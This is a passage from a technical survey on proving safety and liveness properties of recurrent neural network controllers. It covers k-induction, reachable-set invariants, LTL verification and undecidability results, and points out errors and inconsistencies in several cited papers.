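Amir and colleagues also searched for the conditions under which Aurora always lowers its rate. They used the sending ratio, which is the rate at which data leaves the sender divided by the rate at which it arrives. A high ratio means that the network is losing data, so the controller should slow down. They trained several copies of Aurora and found that the copies followed different rules even though they earned about the same average reward during training. Some failed to slow down only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, the failure depended on how high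 the ratios were.

The proof for DeepRM uses neither k-induction nor this history of observations. It drops the limits on how busy the system is and shows that, when all the waiting jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks starting job 2 above waiting. DeepRM therefore satisfies one desired property, that it does not wait when all resources are free, but always violates two others, which require it to wait when no resources are left.

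### An error in the encoded property

The longest of the Aurora proofs turned out to be wrong. Amir and colleagues had reported a proof with k = 5 that Aurora does not keep its rate steady or raise it forever while it is losing a lot of data. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, checked this property and three others from the whiRL papers with their own tool, Reinfier. Their results matched whiRL's on the other three, but they found this one to be false. The whiRL team confirmed the mistake, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an incorrect encoding of the property.

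Yang and colleagues also narrowed the range of sending ratios to see when the property starts to hold. It fails when the ratios can lie anywhere between 2 and 100, but holds once the lower limit reaches about 50. The upper limit is then about twice the lower, which fits the rule that Amir and colleagues found in some copies of Aurora.

It is also unclear which property the other Aurora proof establishes. Amir and colleagues describe it as showing that the rate eventually increases under excellent conditions. Yang and colleagues list a property with that meaning as false according to both tools, and a weaker one, that the rate does not stay unchanged forever, as proved by both. They do not explain the discrepancy. The proof with k = 2 may therefore concern the weaker property.

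Neither problem affects the logic of k-induction. If a query does not express the intended property, the verifier can answer it correctly without proving that property. Such errors are easier to make with longer chains, because the query has to describe every transition between copies as well as the property.

### Progress toward a goal, and the missing test on RNNs

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) later used k-induction to prove that a controller reaches its goal, which is to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The spacecraft sometimes moves away from its target before approaching again, so the method checks whether the distance has shrunk after several steps instead of after each one. It measures distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which suits a verifier because it is piecewise linear, and it divides the possible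 states into regions that Marabou checks separately.

No published k-induction proof appears to cover a network with its own hidden state. The speaker-recognition networks from 2020 would be a direct test of the method. On N8,0 at length 20, the star method proved at least 15 robustness properties that RnnVerify could not, and induction with a larger k might prove some of them. A step check with k = 2 would contain only 16 recurrent ReLUs.

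## Invariants computed from reachable states, 2020 to 2025

Several groups have computed an invariant from the network itself, instead of searching for the slopes of a bound whose linear shape is fixed in advance. They start with the set of initial states and compute every state the network can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the states collected so far form an inductive invariant, because every state that can follow them is already included.

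Computing the reachable states can end quickly. For example, suppose a single memory unit m starts at 0 and is updated to ReLU(x − m), with inputs x between 0 and 1. After one step, m can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The range is the same after two steps, so the computation stops with the exact range.

Often the set of reachable states never stops growing. The unit ReLU(m/2 + x), with the same inputs, can reach 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Its value always stays below 2, but every step adds new states. The range from 0 to 2 is an inductive invariant, since 2/2 + 1 = 2, yet collecting reachable states never produces it. A practical method may therefore have to enlarge the set beyond the states it has collected, which may add a state that violates the property.

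### Polytopes for a decision-making task

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to RNNs that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. In the random dot motion task, a person or animal watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right overall. At each step, the RNN receives one number for the evidence and another that marks the response period. A trial has 110 steps, with 10 before the dots appear, 50 with the dots shown and 50 for the response. The network has made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5.

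The network has only 7 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues made it much smaller, without hurting its performance on the task, by adapting a method for training networks that are easier to verify.

The method represents sets of hidden states as polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat faces, such as polygons in two dimensions. To move a polytope forward one step, a MILP solver lists every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur inside it. The step is linear for each pattern, so the method cuts the polytope into one piece per pattern, moves the corners of each piece and computes its new faces. In a two-neuron example from the paper, three of the four patterns are possible, so one polytope becomes three.

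This is exact apart from rounding errors, which Zhang and colleagues believe are insignificant. They also tried SPACER, a general verification program that uses exact arithmetic, but it took more than 20 hours. The polytopes can multiply at every step, so they tested two ways to control their number.

One method is to merge pieces once there are more than 50 polytopes. The program replaces the pieces that came from the same polytope with the smallest polytope that contains them all. If a merged polytope later overlaps the forbidden region, the program returns to the step where merging began and continues from the original pieces. This process always ends because there are finitely many exact pieces.

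The other approach is to look for an invariant. The program takes a polytope P and computes its image after one step. If the image lies inside P, every later state does too, as long as the input range stays the same. Otherwise the program moves the faces of P outwards until they enclose the image, trims the result to a box so that it stays bounded, and tries again. If P grows into the forbidden region, the program discards it, takes one exact step and starts again from the pieces that step produces.

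The faces of the starting polytope act as a template, since the enlargement mostly moves existing faces. The starting faces come from the network's reachable states, so they may include a bound on a sum, like the one that helped with the earlier two-unit layer, without anyone specifying it.

Each invariant holds only for the input range used to compute it, so the dot period and the response period need separate invariants. During the dot period, the program must also check whether P can lead to a wrong choice later. It estimates the later outputs with simple intervals and discards P if the estimate includes unsafe outputs.

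### Results on the dot-motion network

The main property was that the network makes the correct choice whenever all the evidence falls within a given range on one side of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes for each. The property was false for the three ranges around the weakest positive signal and true for the other 27. The table shows how many ranges each method settled. In the "easy" ranges, simple intervals were enough.

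| Ranges | Exact polytopes | With merging | With invariants | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 easy | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 hard, positive evidence | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 hard, negative evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The paper gives a total of 25 for merging, but its rows add up to 26. Merging and invariants could in principle work together, but combining them often gave worse results because the search for an invariant then started from a coarser polytope.

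In the hard positive cases, the number of polytopes grew very quickly. An invariant helped because the program no longer had to follow a polytope through the rest of a phase. In the negative cases, the number of faces grew very quickly, reaching about 100,000 within the first 15 steps. Star sets do not list their faces, and both star-set methods solved these cases in half a second on average.

Switching the invariant search to star sets would not solve this problem. The search must test whether one set lies inside another, and for star sets this test requires converting them to polytopes with explicit faces.

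A harder property concerned whether a single strong sample could trigger a choice against all the other evidence. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and exact star sets settled 29. According to the paper, each method settled four cases that the other did not, but that would make their totals equal. The reported average times match the totals of 23 and 29, so the counts of four are probably the mistake.

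### Agents that change their own inputs

A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so a proof has to track the environment's state as well as the hidden state. This isn't necessary in the dot-motion task, because the network's output has no effect on the evidence.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proposed an algorithm for "always" properties, which require a condition C on the environment to hold at every step, with no limit on length. It has three stages:

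1. Go backwards through the layers and compute sets of values that keep each recurrent layer inside its own set.
2. Use these sets to compute every action the agent might take while the environment satisfies C, whatever it has observed before.
3. Ask a MILP solver whether any of these actions can take a state in C outside C.

If none can, and the initial states satisfy C, then C holds at every step by induction. This argument depends on the second stage including every possible action. Hosseini and Lomuscio say this is straightforward to show but give no proof. The pseudocode also starts with C as the last layer's set, although that layer produces actions and C contains environment states. They report no experiments.

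The algorithm returns False if the solver finds a transition out of C, but this shows only that C is not inductive. For example, if C limits the angle of a pole, a pole that is exactly at the limit and still falling will leave C whatever action is taken, even if it never reaches that state under the controller.

The last stage also ignores which action goes with which state. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives an example in which this makes a proof impossible. A counter starts at 0, and the controller outputs the action −1 to add 1 to the counter or the action 1 to reset it to 0. A controller that resets the counter exactly when it reaches 3 keeps it between 0 and 3 forever. But a proof that uses only the fact that the action is −1 or 1 has to allow the action −1 when the counter is at 3, which raises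 the counter to 4.

The remedy is to add a condition linking the two, that the action is −1 when the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when it is at 3. Zhou and Tripakis call such a condition a bridge. They study feed-forward controllers and assume a given candidate invariant. A neural network verifier produces the bridge by bounding the controller's outputs for states inside the candidate. An SMT solver, a general program for solving logical formulas with arithmetic, then checks that the environment cannot leave the candidate while the bridge holds.

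The algorithm starts with the whole candidate as one region. If the environment check fails, the algorithm splits the region and bounds the outputs in each part, which usually gives tighter limits on the actions. If every state in some region leads outside the candidate, the candidate is not inductive and the search stops.

Zhou and Tripakis checked candidate invariants in seconds for controllers with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons by checking the controller and the environment separately. A single combined query timed out after an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. For an RNN, the candidate would also have to describe the hidden state, and the bridge would have to bound the next hidden state as well as the action. An engineer can often describe a safe region by position and speed, but hidden units rarely have such a clear meaning.

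### Growing from the start and shrinking from everywhere

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti addressed both problems in a 2025 AAMAS conference paper. Their algorithm finds its own invariant and advances the environment and the hidden state together, so each action stays linked to the state that produced it.

The algorithm follows two sequences of sets. I₀ contains the initial states, I₁ the states reachable after one step, and so on. M₀ contains every state, reachable or not, and M₁, M₂ and later sets contain whatever can remain after one step, two steps and so on. At each depth t, up to a chosen limit, the algorithm does the following:

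- It returns False if a state in I_t breaks the property.
- It returns True if every state in M_(t−1) satisfies the property.
- It returns True if every state in I_t already appeared in an earlier I set.

If it reaches the depth limit without an answer, it returns Unknown.

When the I sets stop growing, their union is the minimal invariant. It contains exactly the reachable states, which every other inductive invariant must also contain. For ReLU(x − m), the sets stop growing at depth 2.

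The M sets start too large and shrink. For the same unit, M₀ contains every number from 0 upwards. Since x is at most 1 and m is never negative, M₁ contains only the numbers from 0 to 1. This proves that the value never exceeds 1.

The proof from the M sets resembles k-induction, except that it allows the k earlier states to be anything instead of assuming they are good. The algorithm checks only the state that follows. Both methods check the opening steps separately. k-induction can therefore prove anything the M sets can prove in k steps, with the same k, because it proves the same conclusion from stronger assumptions.

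The reverse is false. A unit that starts at 0 and updates its value m to ReLU(m) stays at 0 forever. Ordinary induction proves that its value is at most 1, because m ≤ 1 implies ReLU(m) ≤ 1. But every M set for this unit contains all nonnegative numbers, because ReLU leaves them unchanged.

The M sets are therefore useful only when the effect of an old hidden state wears off within a few steps. In ReLU(m/2 + x), the effect halves at each step. Even so, if m can be arbitrarily large, then so can m/2, and the M sets never shrink. They do shrink if M₀ has a finite upper limit. With a limit of 100, the largest value after k steps is

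2 + 98/2^k,

which drops below 3 when k = 7. With a limit of 1,000, it takes 10 steps. By comparison, ordinary induction proves the bound of 3 immediately, because m ≤ 3 gives a new value of at most 2.5.

The starting limit needs a proof of its own. For ReLU(m/2 + x), a limit of 100 is inductive, because a memory value of at most 100 gives a new value of at most 51. For ReLU(m + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, the same limit is wrong, since 34 inputs of 3 push the memory value above 100. M₀ would then leave out reachable states, and the algorithm could accept a false property as proved. A MILP solver generally needs finite limits on the inputs to each ReLU, so for many ReLU networks this part of the algorithm works only after someone has found an invariant for the hidden state by other means.

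The paper calls the result a maximal invariant, although a larger one may exist. In the example with a starting limit of 100, the M sets give a range from 0 to about 2.77 after seven steps, but the range from 0 to 3 is also inductive and satisfies the property.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti first compute the sets with simple intervals and use an exact MILP if the intervals fail. In one of their examples, a unit adds

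ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

to its memory, with both inputs between 0 and 1. This amount is never positive, so the memory stays at 0. Intervals treat the two ReLUs separately and allow an increase of 1 at every step, so they never settle. The exact hidden-state sets stop growing after one step. A linear bound with slope 0 would also pass its invariant check, because the verifier examines both ReLUs together.

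### The Cart Pole results

Cart Pole is a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti trained three RNN controllers for this task. The first has one recurrent layer of 16 units, the second has one layer of 32 units, and the third has two layers of 16 units. The property to be proved was that, if the cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, the pole's angle always stays within a limit and the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre.

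They allowed a depth of 9 and 10,000 seconds per run. These are the results under the column headings in the paper, with the angles converted to degrees:

| Network | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | Violated (depth 2, 2.7 s) | Violated (depth 1, 2.3 s) | Violated (depth 1, 2.0 s) | Violated (depth 1, 2.3 s) |
| 32 units | Minimal invariant (depth 3, 41.3 s) | Timed out (depth 9) | No invariant (depth 8, 7,571.2 s) | Timed out (depth 9) |
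| 2 × 16 units | Maximal invariant (depth 1, 9.8 s) | Maximal invariant (depth 1, 5.3 s) | Maximal invariant (depth 1, 9.3 s) | Minimal invariant (depth 2, 11.7 s) |

These results conflict. A pole that always stays within 4.5° also stays within 18°, so the proof for the 32-unit network at 4.5° should also cover the other limits in its row. In the first row, a state that breaks the 18° limit after one step also breaks the 4.5° limit after one step, but the table gives depth 2 for 4.5°. In the last row, the M set that proves the 9° limit should also prove the 18° limit at the same depth.

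Most of these conflicts disappear if the columns are in reverse order, so the headings are probably wrong. The 16-unit network would then break the 18° limit after two steps and the tighter limits after one. The 32-unit network would stay within 18° but exceed 6°, since the pseudocode stops early without an invariant only when it finds a violation. The two-layer network passes at all four limits in either order.

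The 32-unit row still has a problem. The angle limit does not affect whether the reachable states stop growing, so if they stop at depth 3 in one run, the other three runs should also end by depth 3, but those runs continued to depth 8 or 9.

The maximal invariants at depth 1 are also hard to explain. The stated range for the cart extends 4.8 units either side of the centre, so M₀ includes cart positions far outside the limit of 1. For M₁ to satisfy the property, a cart at either end would have to move at least 3.8 units towards the centre in one step. The program may have started from a smaller set of states than the stated range. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti conclude that the two-layer controller keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, but this result needs an independent check.

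The proofs also concern a simplified cart, because the MILP replaces the trigonometric functions in the real cart's equations with piecewise-linear approximations. Over an unlimited number of steps, even a small approximation error could let the real cart drift out of a set that the simplified cart never leaves. The proofs would carry over to the real cart if the approximation gave a range of next states that always included the true one.

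### Precision and cost beside linear bounds

The three small units in this section and the earlier ones show when each kind of invariant works well. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 for the first two units and between −3 and 3 for the third.

| Unit | True maximum of m at step 20 | Best linear bound at step 20 | Do the reachable states stop growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − m) | 1 | 19 | Yes |
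| ReLU(m/2 + x) | Just under 2 | 19 | No |
| ReLU(m + x) | 57 | 57 | No |

A linear bound is exact for the unit that accumulates its inputs, and that unit's reachable states never stop growing. For the other two units, the bound keeps rising long after the true values have levelled off. Jacoby and colleagues gave this as the reason their tool proved less on longer sequences.

An upper bound of the form c + α(t − 1) would help with such units. For ReLU(m/2 + x), setting c = 2 and α = 0 would give the constant bound m ≤ 2. One invariant check proves this bound for every length, although neither the original template nor the union of reachable states can express it. The search would have to find c as well as α for each bound.

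Exact reachable sets keep the relations between hidden units that are lost when each unit is bounded separately, but they require more computation with every step. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti measured this growth on a simulated lunar lander controlled by an RNN with two layers of 32 units. Their method took 50.4 seconds to check a 6° limit on the lander's angle at five steps and 396.2 seconds at ten. RNSVerify took 8,648.9 seconds at five steps and timed out at six.

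By contrast, the invariant check for a linear bound always uses one copy of the network. Computing reachable states is therefore practical mainly when the set of states stops growing within a few steps, or when enlarging it soon produces an invariant. The sets that Zhang and Xu use for closed-loop RNNs avoid much of the splitting, so they might make the computation practical in more cases.

### Estimating how many hidden states are bad

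Both linear bounds and enlarged sets can include hidden states that no real history produces. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this often makes the results too pessimistic to be useful. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates how much of the hidden-state space would lead to an undesired action in a given situation, such as driving forward when an obstacle is ahead.

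The tool runs the trained controller, collects the hidden states that occur, and trains a classifier to recognise similar ones. It then samples hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many of them lead to the undesired action. For a group of cooperating agents, the result is the highest estimate for any one agent.

The aim is an estimate that is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. For independent samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with

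ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, or about 26,500 when ε and δ are both 0.01. This number does not depend on the number of hidden units or the length of the history. Marzari and Marchesini show that computing the share exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

A low estimate is much weaker than an invariant because it cannot prove an "always" property. If no sample leads to the undesired action, the share of bad hidden states is probably small, but it may not be zero. The classifier can also wrongly reject a hidden state that the controller reaches. The share doesn't measure how often bad states occur, since a controller might spend most of its time in the 1% of hidden states that cause collisions. The estimates could still help engineers compare controllers that are too large for exact methods.

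## Properties that resist these proofs

Some proof attempts fail because the search chose poor slopes, and would succeed with a better search. Others fail for every choice of slopes, possibly because of how quickly the hidden values grow, what the property requires, or which functions the network computes.

### How fast the hidden values grow

The unit ReLU(m/2 + x) from the previous section, with inputs between 0 and 1, always stays below 2, but its best linear bound keeps rising. The memory unit holds 0 at the first step, and an input of 1 raises it to 1, so the bound m ≤ α(t − 1) needs a slope of at least 1. A slope of 1 passes the invariant check and limits the output to

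(t − 1)/2 + 1 = (t + 1)/2.

This proves that the output stays below 3 for four steps. At step 5 the limit is exactly 3, so the property check returns SAT. k-induction cannot lower the slope, because the base check must also allow the value 1 after the first step. The constant bound m ≤ 2 proves the property for every length.

A tool that accepts only the linear template could use more copies of the network in the property check. If the bound m ≤ s − 1 holds at step s, the last output of a chain of k copies starting there is at most 2 + (s − 3)/2^k. Four copies extend the proof from 4 steps to 21, and each further copy roughly doubles the length, but no number of copies proves the property for every length.

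The table compares four kinds of growth, all with inputs between 0 and 1.

| Growth | Example | Largest memory value at step t | At step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | ReLU(m/2 + x) | 2 − 2^(2−t) | Just under 2 |
| Linear | ReLU(m + x) | t − 1 | 19 |
| Quadratic | A second unit that adds up the values of ReLU(m + x) | t(t − 1)/2 | 190 |
| Exponential | ReLU(2m + x) | 2^(t−1) − 1 | 524,287 |

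Quadratic and exponential growth eventually overtake every straight line, so no linear bound holds for all t on units that grow this way. Over a limited sequence length, a linear bound with a steep enough slope can still cover quadratic growth, as in the two-layer accumulator. For ReLU(2m + x), the invariant check fails even on short sequences, for every slope α, once it covers step 2. The bound at step 2 allows m = α, so the next value can be 2α + 1, which exceeds the step 3 limit of 2α.

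Exponential growth can be used to store an entire input sequence in one number. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that does this. In base ten, the unit multiplies its stored value by 10 and adds the next digit, so the inputs 3, 1 and 4 leave 314.

A verifier limited to linear constraints can still check some curved bounds if the curve has its own input. The following construction is not in the 2020 paper. For the quadratic example, add an input q to the snapshot network to represent t(t − 1)/2. This quantity grows by t at each step, so its update rule, q′ = q + t, is linear. The candidate bounds are

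m₁ ≤ t − 1 and m₂ ≤ q.

The first unit's new value is at most t, so the second unit's new value is at most q + t, which equals q′. The bounds are therefore inductive for every t, and they are exact.

The exponential unit has a similar bound, m ≤ p, where p starts at 0 and follows the rule p′ = 2p + 1. But p passes 500 trillion by step 50, and a solver's rounding errors could matter with numbers that large.

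### Fixed limits over unlimited sequences

Suppose the output is w·m, where m is the hidden state and w is a positive weight, and the output must stay below a fixed limit at every step, however long the sequence. If the upper bound on m grows linearly with time, it eventually allows outputs above the limit, so the proof needs a bound that stops growing.

A bound of the form α(t − 1) is constant only if α is 0, which forces m to be 0. The original template can therefore prove a fixed limit on this output only if the unit's value is always 0. Adding the constant term suggested in the previous section removes this restriction.

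If the output is a weighted sum of several memory values, the largest output that the bounds allow rises at each step by

Σ w·α_u (over positive weights) + Σ w·α_l (over negative weights).

This total must not be positive. For example, two units that both count time steps have upper and lower slopes of 1. If the output is their difference, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the linear bounds prove that the output stays at 0 forever.

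A later layer can also remove the dependence on large memory values. The output 5 − ReLU(5 − m) equals the smaller of m and 5, so it never exceeds 5, however loose the bound on m is.

### Claims that something eventually happens

An upper bound on the hidden state limits the values it can take but does not guarantee that it will reach any particular one. Proving that the output will eventually reach a target therefore requires a different method, such as a ranking argument, which finds a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the network reaches the target.

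If a unit computes ReLU(m + x) with inputs between 0.5 and 1, its output eventually reaches 10, because the distance 10 − m falls by at least 0.5 per step. The linear template can express this argument as the lower bound m ≥ 0.5(t − 1), which passes the invariant check. With this bound, the output at step 20 is at least 0.5·19 + 0.5 = 10, so a property check at t = 20 proves that the output reaches 10 by that step. If the inputs can also be 0, the output may never reach 10, because the unit can stay at 0 forever.

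Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, the source of the Cart Pole proofs in the previous section, study such claims in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how events follow one another over time. They use three methods: checking every run up to a fixed length, searching for a run that returns to an earlier state, and finding an invariant. Their table of what each method can settle amounts to the following for the most common claims:

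| Claim | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A always holds | Invariant | Fixed-length check |
| A eventually holds | Fixed-length check | Repeating run, invariant |
| B holds until A does | Fixed-length check | Fixed-length check, repeating run, invariant |

An entry means the method works in some cases, not all. An invariant refutes "eventually A" by showing that A never holds. A repeating run refutes it because the system can repeat the loop forever without reaching A. Hosseini and colleagues do not use ranking arguments, so they can prove "eventually A" only by finding a number of steps within which every run reaches A.

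Their pseudocode for the repeating run has an error. At each step it collects all the states that runs can reach without satisfying A, and it reports a loop if the sets for two steps share a state. But two different runs can visit the same state at different times. Suppose an object starts at position 1 or 2 and moves one unit towards 0 at each step. Every run reaches 0. But position 1 is in both the starting set and the set after one step, so the algorithm would wrongly report that some run never reaches 0. A correct query must require one run to visit the same state twice.

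The paper's argument about "release" claims has a similar mistake. These claims say that A must hold up to and including the step at which B first holds, or forever if B never does. The argument combines a repeating run in which B never holds with evidence that A fails, but A might fail only in a different run, after B has held and A is no longer required. A fixed-length check can refute such claims correctly.

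Even a correct search for loops fails to refute some false claims, because hidden values may never repeat exactly. For example, if the input x is always 1, a hidden value m updated to ReLU(m/2 + x) never repeats and never reaches 3. The constant bound of 2 on m refutes the claim that m eventually reaches 3.

Hosseini and colleagues tested "eventually" properties on a pendulum that a controller should swing upright, using three RNN controllers and four definitions of upright. They couldn't settle any of the twelve cases with simple intervals, so they used the exact MILP. For the controller with two recurrent layers, verification exceeded the 10,000-second limit under the three stricter definitions.

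### Comparing two runs

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, one might require that changing every input by at most 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.05, whatever the original inputs were. The snapshot network cannot express this because it contains only one hidden state. The verifier needs two copies of the network with separate memory values m and n, and a constraint that keeps their inputs x and y within 0.01 of each other.

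The bounds must also relate the two copies. For ReLU(m/2 + x), separate bounds allow each memory value to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so they allow a difference of 2. A direct bound on the difference works much better. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the new difference is at most

|m − n|/2 + 0.01.

If |m − n| is at most 0.02, this is also at most 0.02. The bound is inductive for every length and proves the property. For ReLU(m + x), the corresponding bound is 0.01(t − 1), which grows linearly with time.

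The speaker-recognition queries did not need a second copy of the network because they compared every changed input with one fixed recording, whose winning speaker Jacoby and colleagues had already computed. Their proofs therefore cover only inputs near the chosen recordings. Proving a claim about all recordings would double the number of ReLUs in each query and require bounds on the differences between hidden units.

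Comparing two networks can be harder still. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of ReLU RNNs, whether both assign the same probability to every string. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU RNN, whether a smaller one assigns the same probabilities.

### Counting and parity

A network can record whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. Let p be 0 for even and 1 for odd, and let every input x be 0 or 1. The new value is |p − x|, which two recurrent units can compute as

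a′ = ReLU(a + b − x) and b′ = ReLU(x − a − b), with p = a + b.

In fact, p is never 0.5, but linear inequalities joined by "and" describe a convex region, which contains every point on the line between any two of its points. A convex region that includes states with p = 0 and p = 1 therefore also includes states with p = 0.5, no matter how many inequalities or bounds on sums are added.

The proof needs the case distinction "p = 0 or p = 1", which is inductive because |p − x| is again 0 or 1 in each case. A MILP solver can handle this choice with a binary variable. If a verifier accepts only convex input conditions, each case can be checked with a separate query. A network that tracks ten independent yes-or-no facts could require 1,024 cases, unless some of the facts can be proved separately.

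The proof also requires whole-number inputs. If the verifier allows x = 0.5, the network really can reach p = 0.5. A convex region also fails to relate parity to the count. If it includes "count 0, even" and "count 2, even", it must include their midpoint, "count 1, even", which is wrong.

Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* that no algorithm can always decide whether a program has a suitable invariant with case distinctions, represented as a union of polyhedra. This holds even for programs whose steps are linear formulas with no conditions attached. For simple linear loops, an algorithm does exist.

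### Gated networks

An LSTM, the gated type of RNN mentioned earlier, has a memory cell c and a hidden value h, which it updates by

c′ = f·c + i·g and h′ = o·tanh(c′).

The gates f, i and o are sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1, and g is a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current input and the previous h. A feed-forward verifier would have to handle sigmoid, tanh and the product of two variables, whereas the queries in earlier sections needed only linear operations and ReLU.

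Growth is less of a problem in LSTMs than in ReLU networks. Since f, i and g are at most 1 in size, |c| can rise by at most 1 per step, so |c| ≤ t − 1 is inductive for any weights. A constant bound also exists if the inputs stay in a fixed range. Because h always lies between −1 and 1, the sum entering the f gate then has a maximum, so the gate never exceeds some φ below 1, and |c| ≤ 1/(1 − φ) is inductive. In a GRU, another common gated network, the new hidden value is a weighted average of the old one and a tanh, so it stays between −1 and 1.

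These bounds can be very loose. For a sigmoid gate, 1/(1 − φ) equals 1 + e^z, which is about 149 when z = 5. A wide range also makes the products harder to approximate. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and c between 0 and C. The standard linear constraints on their product p are

p ≥ 0, p ≥ C·f + c − C, p ≤ C·f and p ≤ c.

At f = 1/2 and c = C/2, the true product is C/4, but the constraints allow any value from 0 to C/2. With C = 149, the error can be as large as 37. Splitting the ranges of f and c reduces this error but adds more cases to check.

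Jacoby and colleagues said their method could extend to LSTMs and GRUs but left this for future work. Hosseini and colleagues wrote their definitions to include LSTMs and newer state-space models such as Mamba, but they tested only plain RNNs, and their solver needs piecewise-linear approximations of smooth functions. The star-set method for LSTM audio classifiers and Lin and Hong's splitting method, which allows tighter linear bounds on tanh and sigmoid, handle only fixed-length sequences and do not look for an invariant.

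### The undecidability theorem

Better templates and faster solvers cannot remove every failure. Hosseini and colleagues proved that LTL verification of agents with memory is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every system and every property. The proof relies on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts.

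The proof uses a single RNN agent in a trivial environment, where the agent observes the whole state and its action becomes the next state, so the system only runs the RNN. Since an RNN can simulate any Turing machine, determining what the RNN will eventually output can require determining whether the machine halts.

For this last step, the appendix cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues about the probability an RNN assigns to a whole string. That probability is a product over many steps, so it is not an output that the agent produces at any one step. Another result in the same paper gives a more direct proof. For any Turing machine, Chen and colleagues construct a ReLU RNN in which the difference between two neurons' values is always 0 if the machine never halts. If the machine halts after T steps, the difference is 1 at step T and 0 at all other steps. If the agent outputs this difference,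 the claim "the output eventually exceeds 1/2" is true exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided all such claims would solve the halting problem.

The RNN can store the tape in its hidden values as digits of numbers. To read a symbol, it must distinguish numbers that start with different digits, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot jump from one answer to another. Leaving gaps between the possible numbers solves this. For example, the network can write the symbols 0 and 1 as the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. A stored number s then lies between 0.25 and 0.5 if its first symbol is 0, and between 0.75 and 1 if it is 1. The function

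ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3)

gives the correct symbol in both ranges and changes gradually in the gap.

The agent does not need memory if the environment has some. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) store the tape in the environment's state and conclude that "eventually" claims are undecidable for feed-forward agents too. Hosseini and colleagues object that the proof in a later version of this work builds a discontinuous function from ReLUs, which is impossible. Encoding the tape with gaps between the possible values avoids the need for a discontinuity, so the objection applies to that construction but not necessarily to the theorem.

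The theorem rules out a method that always finishes with the right answer for every RNN and every property that has no time limit. A method that may also answer "unknown" could still succeed on particular networks, even many of them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable, though answering them can take a very long time. Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2020 that bounded verification is PSPACE-hard for feed-forward agents, so an algorithm that is fast in all cases is very unlikely.

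The theorem rules out any formula that uses the size of the network to calculate a length at which checking can safely stop. Such a formula would also give the maximum time a Turing machine needs to halt, which would make the halting problem decidable.

The theorem also limits any fixed kind of invariant that a computer can list and check. For example, some ReLU RNNs have true "always" properties that no finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients can prove. If such unions could prove every true "always" property, a program could test them one after another while also checking for violations at lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide a problem that the theorem shows is undecidable.

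For ordinary programs, it can be impossible even to determine whether a proof of a given kind exists. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, considers invariants made of one convex polyhedron, with any number of faces, for each program location. He constructs a program that simulates a simple computer and records the time t and the number t(t + 1)/2, using only linear arithmetic. The program never reaches its bad state. If the simulated computer halts, a suitable set of polyhedra exists. If it runs forever, some polyhedron must contain infinitely many points on a parabola, and therefore a straight ray along which t keeps growing. The parabola rises away from this ray, so the polyhedron contains points below the curve. The program can reach the bad state from such points, so no set of polyhedra can prove that it never does.

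By contrast, Monniaux notes that an algorithm can decide whether a suitable invariant exists when the directions of the faces are fixed and only their positions are unknown. A search for slopes in a fixed template can therefore prove that none exist. Monniaux's theorem concerns programs that can switch between separate sets of instructions, so it does not automatically apply to the continuous step of a ReLU RNN.

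All these results assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, an RNN with eight 32-bit hidden values has at most 2^256 hidden states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but no computer could check them one by one.

### What an inconclusive answer can mean

When a tool returns "unknown", the answers to its separate queries help to narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Typical result | Next step |
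|---|---|---|
| The property is false | Property check is SAT | Search for a full input sequence that violates it |
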